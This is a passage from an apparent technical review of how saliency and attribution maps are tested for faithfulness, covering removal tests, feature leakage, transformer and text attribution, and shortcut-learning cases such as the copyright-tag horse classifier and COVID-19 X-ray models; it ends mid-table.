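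Smoothness may be part of the explanation. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, and Grad-CAM scored slightly better than the paper's own method, whose maps are more detailed. The gap disappeared after the researchers blurred their maps. A new network can probably guess an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't guess a whole missing wheel. Another complication is that if a map cuts out a goose precisely, the new network can learn to recognise the goose from the outline of the hole.

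### A retrained network is a different network

ROAR avoids the problem of strange images by training a new network on the altered images, so it no longer tests the network that the map describes. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* raises this objection, and Hooker and colleagues acknowledge it. If a photograph contains the same information twice and the original network used only one copy, the new network can learn to use the other after the highlighted copy is removed. Accuracy then stays high even though the map was right. Hooker and colleagues argue that removing more pixels should eventually cause a sudden drop in accuracy, when the last copy is removed.

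Their demonstration of the need for retraining shows that the two questions can have very different answers. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label, and fitted a linear model. When they removed the 12 uninformative features first, the original model's accuracy quickly collapsed. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they started removing the informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining is misleading, since it makes the worst possible ranking look good.

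But the original model really did use those 12 features. All 16 shared a common source of noise, and the model could use the uninformative ones to subtract it. A smaller example makes this clear. Let z determine the label, let η be noise about as large as z, and suppose that the features are

- x₁ = 0.2z + η
- x₂ = 0.1z + η
- x₃ = η

with a little separate noise in each. The least-squares model is then close to a multiple of x₁ − x₃, in which the noise cancels. It relies on x₃, which contains no information about z, and hardly uses x₂. Without x₃ the model is left with x₁, which is mostly noise, and its accuracy falls almost to guessing. A retrained model can recover by using x₁ − x₂. A map that highlighted x₃ would be faithful to the original model, yet ROAR would count it as a mistake.

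ROAR therefore measures which pixels contain information about the label that a new network can't get elsewhere. Those pixels often overlap with the ones the original network relies on, but the two sets can differ.

### Comparing the highest-ranked pixels with the lowest

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind gradient maps directly: pixels with larger gradients, ignoring the sign, should matter more to the prediction. They argue that ROAR can't settle this because it looks only at the top of the ranking. Their measure, DiffROAR, uses two retrained networks. One sees only the top k% of each image's pixels, the other sees only the bottom k%, and everything else is black:

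DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%.

If the two networks reach 60% and 45%, the score is 15 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for naming the class than those with the largest.

They used four image datasets and averaged the results over five runs. They used small, fully connected networks for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They used convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, which has 80,000 ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes.

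For ordinary networks, the assumption held on SVHN, where the score was positive at every level. On Fashion-MNIST, the gradient ranking was generally no better than a random one. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, whose images most resemble everyday photographs, the score was negative when the networks saw less than about 40% of the pixels, meaning the gradient ranking did worse than a random one.

Adversarially trained networks did much better. They had positive scores on all four data sets, and the scores rose with the size of the perturbations used in training. On SVHN, with 10% of the pixels visible, they beat the ordinary networks by roughly 10 to 30 points. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of the pixels visible, three other architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training.

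Shah and colleagues got the same result when they filled the removed pixels with random noise instead of black on CIFAR-10, and when they changed the training settings. The gradient of the loss gave the same pattern as the gradient of the class score. Without retraining, however, the results became inconsistent, and the gradient maps of ordinary fully connected networks passed the test.

DiffROAR has the same weakness as ROAR: it assumes that a retrained network learns the same features as the original. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar features, but they accept that this evidence can't be conclusive for photographs. They therefore built a data set in which they knew where the useful pixels were.

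### BlockMNIST

Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, always contains the same meaningless pattern, a square with diagonal lines. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

The trained networks were right 99.99% of the time. Blacking out the null block changed almost none of their answers, so they didn't need it. An accurate map of what they relied on should be bright on the digit and dark on the null block.

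The gradient maps of ordinary networks were bright on both. This happened with a fully connected network and a convolutional one, with other pairs of digits, and with all ten digits. In adversarially trained networks, only the digit was bright.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the digit's changing position was responsible, so they made BlockMNIST-Top, a version in which the digit is always at the top. The gradient maps of ordinary networks then highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. They call the effect in the original version feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image highlights places that are informative only in other images. The map for an image with its digit at the bottom is also bright at the top, because other images have their digits there.

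They ruled out another explanation, that the maps contain leftovers from the networks' random initial weights. Gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training, and the two were uncorrelated.

Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion also highlighted both the digit and the null block on ordinary networks, but none of them highlighted the null block on BlockMNIST-Top. The occlusion result is surprising because blacking out the whole null block did not change the networks' labels. Covering a small patch presumably shifted the class score without changing the label.

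The derivatives are correct. Drawing part of a digit in the null block would change the score, because the network has learned to respond to digits there. Similarly, Birchfield's network had learned to respond to a white square in one corner, so its maps were bright in that corner even for images without a square. Shah and colleagues agree that this seems natural in hindsight, but they worry that a user who wants to know which part of a particular image led to the decision will take the bright null block as the answer.

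### Why leakage occurs

They also proved that leakage can occur in a simple network. Each input consists of d blocks. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains a signal that is positive for one class and negative for the other. The other blocks contain only weak noise. The second half never contains a signal, so no network needs to use it.

The classifier is an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Chizat and Bach had shown that if training such a network converges, it converges to a classifier with the largest possible margin, meaning one that keeps the hardest examples as far as possible from being misclassified. Shah and colleagues proved that, if the noise is weaker than 1/(10d), there is a classifier of this kind whose gradient has exactly the same size in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half. The gradient correctly leaves out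 the blocks that never matter, but it does not identify which block contains the signal in a given input.

The theorem guarantees only that one such classifier exists. There may be others with the same margin that don't leak, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training will produce. An experiment tested this in the simplest case, with ten inputs and no noise. The trained network, which had 10,000 hidden units, classified every test example correctly, and its gradients were equally large for all five inputs that could contain the signal.

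A simple function behaves this way. Suppose one of the first five inputs is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ always gives the right class, and its gradient is 1 for each of the five inputs, whichever one carries the signal.

The same example shows how adversarial training can help. If the signal is x₂ = 1 and an attacker lowers every input by 0.35, the limit that Shah and colleagues used, the sum falls from 1 to 0.65 − 4 × 0.35 = −0.75, which gives the wrong class. A safer function ignores any input between −0.35 and 0.35 and adds up only the excess beyond those limits. Under the same attack it falls from 0.65 to 0.30, which is still positive. Before the attack, its gradient is 1 for x₂ and 0 for the other inputs, so the leak is gone. Ordinary training does not favor this function over the plain sum. In the experiment, the map for the adversarially trained network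 did highlight only the input that contained the signal.

Multiplying the gradient by the input would also fix this small example, because the empty inputs are zero, but not the maps for BlockMNIST, where the null block contains bright lines.

### Questions about computer-generated scenes

The CLEVR-XAI benchmark uses more realistic pictures than the very simple ones in BlockMNIST, with three to ten coloured solids on a grey surface. A network receives a picture and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and only one object is relevant to the answer. Different questions about the same picture can concern different objects, so a method can't succeed by always highlighting whatever stands out. The benchmark doesn't require altering the pictures or retraining the network, so it avoids both of the objections above.

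They measure the share of a map's total brightness that falls on the relevant object. These are the averages for questions that the network answered correctly:

| Method | All objects | Large objects only |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
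| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.77 |

On average, about half of the gradient map's brightness falls outside the relevant object. For large objects, though, the gradient does slightly better than Integrated Gradients and clearly better than Guided Backpropagation, so how this benchmark ranks the methods depends on object size.

Some of the brightness falls on the plain grey surface rather than on any object. Relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients put over 90% of it on the objects, while the gradient put at most 73% there. Feature leakage would produce this result, because the objects are in different places in every picture and one could have appeared in any empty spot. The researchers didn't test that explanation.

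The scores also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. The researchers tried several versions of each method and reported whichever matched the correct answers best, but someone explaining a network in practice doesn't have the correct answers to choose by. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with a grey baseline but only 0.27 with the usual black one.

The benchmark also assumes that the network relies only on the object being asked about. To check this, the researchers repeated the test using only questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02, which supports the assumption.

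### Removal tests in 2026

Researchers still use deletion and insertion as standard measures, and the choice of replacement still affects the results. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied a network that sorts breast MRI scans into those with no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. The network is a transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, so it can leave a patch out of its calculations altogether. They compared this option, attention masking, with filling the patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The plain gradient map was not among the seven methods they tested. These are some of the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

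| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all three methods did about as well as a random order, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse. All three did far better than random with attention masking. The black patches probably obscured this difference because they were darker than anything in the scans, so the network's confidence collapsed whichever patches were covered first. Testing only with black would have wrongly suggested that the maps were uninformative.

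Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods depends on what replaces the pixels. The evidence for this is weaker at the top of the table, where Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places but differ by at most 0.01, well within the margin of error. Their network was also right on only 57% of the test scans, and they leave open whether a better network would produce the same rankings.

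In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) respond to such problems by reporting deletion and insertion tests alongside randomisation tests and tests of whether the map falls on the object. They expect the results to disagree when a network relies on the background.

Other researchers search for the important regions directly instead of ranking pixels by their gradients. A greedy search divides the image into regions, picks the one that gives the highest probability on its own, and then adds the best remaining region at each step. With 64 regions, a complete ranking takes 2,080 runs of the network. The search can also miss regions that are useful only in combination. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching for a set of fixed size instead. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose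 8 regions out of 64, so the paper's method, TRACE, samples some sets at random, keeps those that give the highest probability, and makes their regions more likely to be sampled in the next round.

TRACE was tested on image classifiers and on language models that answer questions about pictures. When one of the language models wrongly said that an object was present, a single edit based on the selected regions corrected the answer in 94% of cases for one model and 96% for another. This is good evidence that the regions affected the answer.

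The method's high insertion and deletion scores are less informative, because TRACE searches for the regions that keep the probability high when the rest of the image is gone, and the insertion test measures nearly the same thing. If the network responds oddly to images with missing parts, the search can select regions because they trigger that response, and those regions will still score well on the test.

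## Do saliency maps work for transformers and for text?

One backward pass computes the gradients of a transformer, as it does for any other network. But methods that do well on convolutional networks can do badly on particular transformers. Text adds another difficulty because each word enters the network as a long list of numbers, while a saliency map must give the word a single score.

### How a transformer handles patches and words

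A transformer works on a list of tokens. In text, these are words or pieces of words, and the network looks up each one's embedding, a learned list of numbers, in a table. In an image, the tokens are square patches. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into an embedding with one linear step. It adds information about each patch's position and includes an extra token, the class token, whose final state determines the class scores.

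A transformer passes information between tokens through attention. For each token, it computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, the network compares that token's query with every token's key, which gives one attention score per token. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the network takes the weighted average of the values. Attention layers alternate with small feed-forward networks that process each token separately.

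A convolutional filter keeps the same weights for every image after training, but attention weights depend on the input, so a token can affect the output both through the value it passes on and through the weight it receives. Suppose two tokens have the values 3 and 1. If their attention scores are equal, each gets a weight of 0.5 and the output is 2. The derivative with respect to the first score is 0.5 × 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 0.5. If the first score is higher by 5, its token gets a weight of 0.993 and the output is 2.99, but the derivative falls to 0.013. The attention weight has saturated, so the gradient still reflects the value that the first token passed on but barely reflects why the network picked that token.

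Transformers also rescale each token's numbers in every layer, which distorts gradient × input scores. Suppose one step divides the list (3, 4) by its length, 5, and the output is the first entry, 0.6. The derivatives are 0.128 and −0.096, so the products are 0.384 and −0.384. They add up to 0 instead of 0.6 because scaling both inputs together, such as by doubling them, doesn't change the output. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) names attention and this kind of normalisation as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable.

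### Thirteen methods on eight networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the objects. The study tested them on one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and seven transformers or hybrids. Two of the methods need ordinary attention with a class token, so they ran only on ViT-B/16.

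They used two scores for how well a map locates the object. The Pointing Game checks whether the map's brightest pixel falls inside the smallest box around the object. The boxes cover 59% of the picture on average, and a randomly placed point scored 0.61. The energy-based version, like the CLEVR-XAI score, is the share of the map's brightness that falls on the object, here within its exact outline. A random map would score 0.18, because the outlined objects cover 18% of the picture on average.

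In this table, the first number in each cell is the Pointing Game score, and the second is the share of the map's brightness that falls on the object. Swin-B computes attention within small windows, and EfficientViT-B2 uses a form of attention that has no softmax and takes less computation.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
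| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Random | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 |

On ViT-B/16, the peak of the gradient map was hardly better placed than a random point, though the peak is only one pixel and summarizes a speckled map poorly. The map as a whole did better, with about two thirds more brightness on the object than chance would give. Small changes to the photograph altered the map about three and a half times as much as on ResNet-50. But on MobileViT-v2, which mixes convolution with attention, the gradient map did slightly better than on ResNet-50, scoring 0.90 and 0.46.

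Grad-CAM scored perfectly on Swin-B even though only half of its map's brightness was on the object, which shows how lenient the box is as a test. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM scored lower than the random point. Nishankar and colleagues found that the features in EfficientViT-B2's last layer vary much less from place to place than Swin-B's, and they suggest that its form of attention spreads information across the whole image.

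To measure how well results carry over from one network to another, the study ranked the saliency methods on each network and correlated the rankings. The average correlation between two networks was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. The networks also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the study can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

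Both scores have the same weakness as the ImageNet localisation contest, because they compare the map with the object, not with what the network used. A map that misses the object may still be faithful if the network relies on the background. A high score doesn't prove that a map is right, either. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks by share of brightness, even though VarGrad doesn't measure how strongly a pixel influences the network's output.

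### Which Grad-CAM?

Grad-CAM was designed for the grid-shaped feature maps of convolutional networks. In a transformer, the user must choose what to use in their place. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six candidates in each layer, including the normalised tokens, the attention weights and the output of the feed-forward network. The user must also choose a layer and decide whether to take the gradients from the class token or average them over the patches, which makes 144 combinations for the 12 layers of ViT-B/16.

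The choice visibly changes the map. On a photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, some its surroundings, and others looked almost like negatives. Maps from the last layer can be nearly blank if they use gradients averaged over the patches, because only the class token goes on to the classifier and the final patch tokens therefore have derivatives of zero.

Wall and colleagues then read 175 papers that had applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or identified whose adaptation they used. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. If a paper reports only that it used Grad-CAM on a transformer, readers can't reproduce the map or rule out that the researchers picked the most convincing one.

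In the August benchmark, Grad-CAM's instability on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 with one implementation and 0.27 with another. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the software and the chosen layer.

### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each step in proportion to their contributions. The total is meant to stay the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) worked out rules for the parts of a transformer where the usual rules fail.

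Attention multiplies a weight by a value, and both depend on the input. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, the output is 2. Gradient × input attributes 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the weight and another 2 to the value, which adds up to twice the output. One of AttnLRP's rules handles such products by splitting the output equally, so the weight and the value each get 1.

AttnLRP treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant. In the earlier example, the first entry of (3, 4) then gets 3/5 = 0.6 and the second gets 0, so the scores correctly add up to the output, 0.6. However, the second score doesn't reflect that raising the second entry would lower the output.

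AttnLRP keeps the ordinary derivative for softmax and assigns the remaining credit to a constant term. This is reasonable because softmax outputs equal weights, not zeros, when all its inputs are zero. However, when nearly all the attention weight is on one token, the rule still assigns almost no credit to the scores that produced that weight.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the whole calculation compactly as

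R(x) = x ⊙ ∇̃z,

where z is the output, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and ∇̃ is a gradient with these changes in its backward pass. The method therefore costs little more than a gradient map. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on vision transformers and on the language model LLaMA 2 by removing the inputs ranked highest and then those ranked lowest and measuring the gap between the two curves. AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives by this measure. For two other language models, Mixtral and Flan-T5, they instead checked how well the highlighted words matched the correct answers in a question-answering data set. They also noticed that the vision transformers gave noisy maps while the language models did not, so they used an extra noise-reducing rule only for images.

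The LRP rules for transformers are still open to revision. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions ignore each token's position, so they break conservation and lose the relevance that belongs to position.

### HiLRP

AttnLRP has no rules for windowed attention, for merging neighbouring patches or for attention without softmax. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reduces such designs to four kinds of operation: linear steps, products, normalisation and rearrangement. Each has one rule, so a new network that uses only these operations needs no new rules. HiLRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. In the paper's test, this preserved 0.82 of the total relevance, compared with 0.29 under AttnLRP's rule.

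They compared the sum of each map with the class score. When they extended AttnLRP to five newer networks without adding the missing rules, the sum was three times the score on Swin-B and zero on the other four. These maps still did well in the Pointing Game, because a map's brightest pixel can be on the object even when the map sums to zero. HiLRP's sums were between 0.13 and 0.77 of the score, and on EfficientViT-B1 most of the score was still missing from the map. The loss occurs mainly at the patch embedding and in convolutional layers, where a noise-reducing rule makes the picture cleaner but less accurate.

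HiLRP scored 0.97 in the Pointing Game on EfficientViT-B2. The paper's summary compares this with 0.55 for competing methods, but that is Grad-CAM's score. SmoothGrad reached 0.92 on the same network and the extended AttnLRP 0.93, so the advantage over the best alternatives is small. In the same study, a fixed bright blob in the centre of every picture, which depends on neither the image nor the network, beat every attribution method on two other location measures, average precision and overlap with the object.

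A more useful comparison was with Shapley values for segments of the image, which the researchers estimated from 64 random orders for each of 50 photographs. These are the rank correlations:

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Gradient map | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The margin of error is about ±0.06, so HiLRP clearly beats Grad-CAM only on EfficientViT-B2. The gradient map's low correlations are expected, since it measures sensitivity while Shapley values measure contributions.

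### A faithfulness score that measures noise

Both studies also used a popular measure called Faithfulness Correlation. It changes a random set of pixels, records how far the class score drops, and adds up the map's values for those pixels. It repeats this with other random sets, then computes the correlation between the drops in score and the sums. A faithful map should score close to 1.

In the August benchmark, the averages for every method and network lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no sign that any method was better than another. The HiLRP study gives the same range for 118 combinations of method and network and concludes that the measure is indistinguishable from noise. It attributes this to the transformers, whose scores barely change when part of the image is hidden.

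That can't be the whole explanation, because the scores for ResNet-50 were just as close to zero. The settings are a likelier cause. Each set contained 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and the August benchmark used only 20 sets per image. Even if the falls and the sums were unrelated, a correlation based on 20 pairs would vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.23, which is almost exactly what the researchers observed. The measure might work with more and larger sets.

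The reported averages also cast doubt on the sample size, because they are much more scattered than the roughly 0.007 that noise of this size should produce over 1,000 images. The two studies share a first author and most of their scores for the older methods, but HiLRP reports using 100 images for its full comparison. With 100 images, a Pointing Game score of 0.65 would have a standard error of about 0.05, and the gradient map's small lead over a random point on ViT-B/16 could be luck.

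### From an embedding to a score for a word

A pixel can get slightly brighter, but there is no word that is slightly more "good" than "good". The gradient for text is therefore taken with respect to the embedding, and it has one derivative for each of the embedding's numbers. Suppose a token has the embedding (1, 2) and the gradient is (3, −1). There are two common ways to turn this into one score:

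- The norm is √(3² + (−1)²) = 3.16. It gives the steepest rate at which the output can change as the embedding moves, in whichever direction is steepest.
- The dot product is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. This is gradient × input, summed over the embedding, and it estimates how much the token adds to the output compared with an embedding of zeros.

The gradient norm and the dot product of the gradient with the embedding can rank tokens differently. A second token with the embedding (2, 0) and the gradient (1, 1) has a gradient norm of only 1.41 but a dot product of 2. A paper that reports "gradient saliency" for text should state which measure it used.

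Neither score gives the effect of replacing the word with another, because that effect depends on the replacement. If the replacement has the embedding (2, 2), the embedding changes by (1, 0), and the gradient predicts that the output will rise by 3. Embeddings of real words may also lie far apart, so the slope at one word may be a poor guide to the output at another.

Text avoids one problem that images have. In the weight randomisation test, Integrated Gradients kept showing the outline of the photograph because it multiplies by the input. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Randomising the top layer was enough to make the attributions unrelated to the originals, with or without multiplying by the input. Embeddings have no outlines to carry over, and the positive and negative terms summed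 for each word tend to cancel.

### A map for each generated token

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token and adds it to the text. To explain a generated token, software differentiates that token's logit with respect to the embeddings of all the tokens before it, including those the model generated. Each generated token thus has its own map, with one score for each earlier token. With a prompt of 100 tokens, the map for the first generated token has 100 scores and the map for the fiftieth has 149.

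This makes long answers hard to explain. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 times 3, and the model works out "51" in its reasoning, then repeats it as the answer. The map for the final "51" may highlight the earlier "51" and leave the 17 and the 3 dark, although the answer came from them.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deals with this by linking the maps into a graph that traces the answer back through the intermediate tokens to the prompt. The researchers compared the graph with ordinary maps on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models by altering the highlighted parts of the prompt and measuring the effect on the output. On two question-answering data sets, with 500 examples and five underlying attribution methods, the graph did better in all 40 comparisons, with an average improvement of 11%. On mathematics problems, the average improvement was 16%. These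 figures compare two ways of using the same scores, and both could still be poor guides to what the model relied on.

### Gradients against random tokens

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether gradients pick out important tokens better than chance does. They used seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and 500 examples from each of four English data sets. For each example, they kept the fifth of the tokens that the attribution ranked highest, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the prediction survived:

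(score with the kept tokens − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text).

In one of their examples, a film review is positive with a score of 0.78. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, and an empty review gives 0.50, so 79% of the prediction survives. They then did the same with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attribution beats, and 50% is chance. These are the win rates for gradients on four of the models:

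| Model | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Logical inference | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.0% | 42.6% | 29.5% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 42.4% | 68.6% | 83.7% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 46.0% | 47.4% | 97.2% | 42.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 55.4% | 91.4% | 53.9% | 55.1% |

Across all seven models, gradients did worse than random tokens in 14 of 28 cases, compared with 4 of 28 for scores based on attention weights. When gradients failed, they often ranked words such as "a" at the start of the sentence above the words that carried the sentiment. But half of the 18 worse-than-random results were between 45% and 50%, so they were closer to uninformative than to misleading.

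The gradient's win rate also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2 on logical inference, it was 14.7% with one prompt and 68.6% with another. With either prompt, GPT-2 was right only about a third of the time, no better than guessing among three answers, so there was little reasoning for a saliency map to show.

As with images, the result can depend on what replaces the removed parts. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced tokens with ones from other examples instead of deleting them, the win rate for attention on logical inference with Llama 3.2 fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while the win rate for the gradient barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. They recommend reporting both results and treating a disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation.

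They also checked whether attributions that matched the words people had marked as reasons were more faithful. The correlation was below 0.04 in the three models they tested, so a map that highlights sensible words is no more likely to show what the model used than one that doesn't.

Some other tests of faithfulness can favour a method because its attribution scores are generally higher, even if it ranks tokens worse. These tests keep each token with a probability equal to its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that they therefore keep more of the text for a method with higher scores. If one method's scores average 0.8 and another's 0.4, the tests keep about 80 of every 100 tokens for the first and about 40 for the second. The prediction will probably change less with 80 tokens, even if the first method's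 ranking is worse. The paper proposes comparing methods at equal amounts of retained text.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition. An attribution is faithful only if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of a specified kind of change, such as masking a token, and the model met such changes in training. The paper argues that gradients fail this test because they describe much smaller changes than the ones people care about. That is a good reason not to use a gradient to predict the effect of deleting a word, though a gradient would meet the same definition for tiny changes to the embedding.

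### Attribution to internal features

The same calculation works for units inside a network. Multiplying a unit's activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation estimates how much the unit contributed. AttnLRP's backward pass also produces a score for every internal unit. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to find influential units in the language model Phi-1.5, then looked for the texts that activated each one most. One unit responded to ice, cold places and winter sports. Switching it off and activating others changed the model's output from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store", which is direct evidence that these units affected the answer. The documentation for LXT, the AttnLRP software library, suggests labelling the features found by sparse autoencoders in the same way. These are separate networks that re-express a model's activity as a large set of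 features, few of them active at once. An internal score is still an estimate based on slopes, so saturation can distort it just as it can distort a pixel's score, but researchers can check it by changing the unit and running the model again.

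## Do saliency maps help people find a model's mistakes?

In a few well-known cases, heat maps led researchers to faults that the model's accuracy had hidden. Maps have been much less helpful in controlled studies, where researchers plant a fault and ask other people to judge the model.

This kind of fault is often named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on the questioner's facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing a face. A Clever Hans model likewise gets its right answers from a spurious feature, also called a shortcut.

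### A horse classifier and a copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that turns the local patterns in a picture into a long list of numbers and applies a linear classifier to the list. The two scored almost the same on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

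The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works for both types of model. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector model's maps highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag in that corner, and the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

Editing the pictures confirmed the finding. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture stopped the Fisher vector model from recognising the horse but hardly changed the network's prediction. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car made the Fisher vector model label the car a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the map because they show directly that the tag could change the model's label.

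The network had a shortcut too, but the researchers missed it when they looked through its maps for all 20 classes. They found it with a program called SpRAy, which sorts the maps for a class into groups of similar ones. Some maps for "aeroplane" highlighted the edges of the image. The researchers had padded the photographs to make them square, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

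### COVID-19 X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 the way several research groups had. The 408 positive X-rays came from websites and figures in scientific articles, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital system. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to tell positive X-rays from negative ones. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain, so the researchers had good reason to suspect a shortcut before they looked at any saliency map.

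They made the maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image's corners, the shoulders, and the markers that label the patient's left or right side.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. To check that the change didn't come merely from disturbing the image, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied the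 odds by about 700.

As a further check that didn't rely on saliency maps, the researchers trained another kind of network to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and vice versa. The network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often also changed the side markers and the edges of the image.

DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing a network at a new hospital isn't enough, because some shortcuts work there too. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both the old and new hospitals. A saliency map might prompt someone to check for such a shortcut if it has a location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast alone could help separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, another public X-ray collection. These are properties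 of the whole image, so a heat map has no particular place to highlight.

### Can people tell a faulty model from a sound one?

In both of these cases, experts investigated their own models. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested whether other people could do the same. They asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and one of three kinds of saliency map. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are some of the median ratings:

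| Model | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
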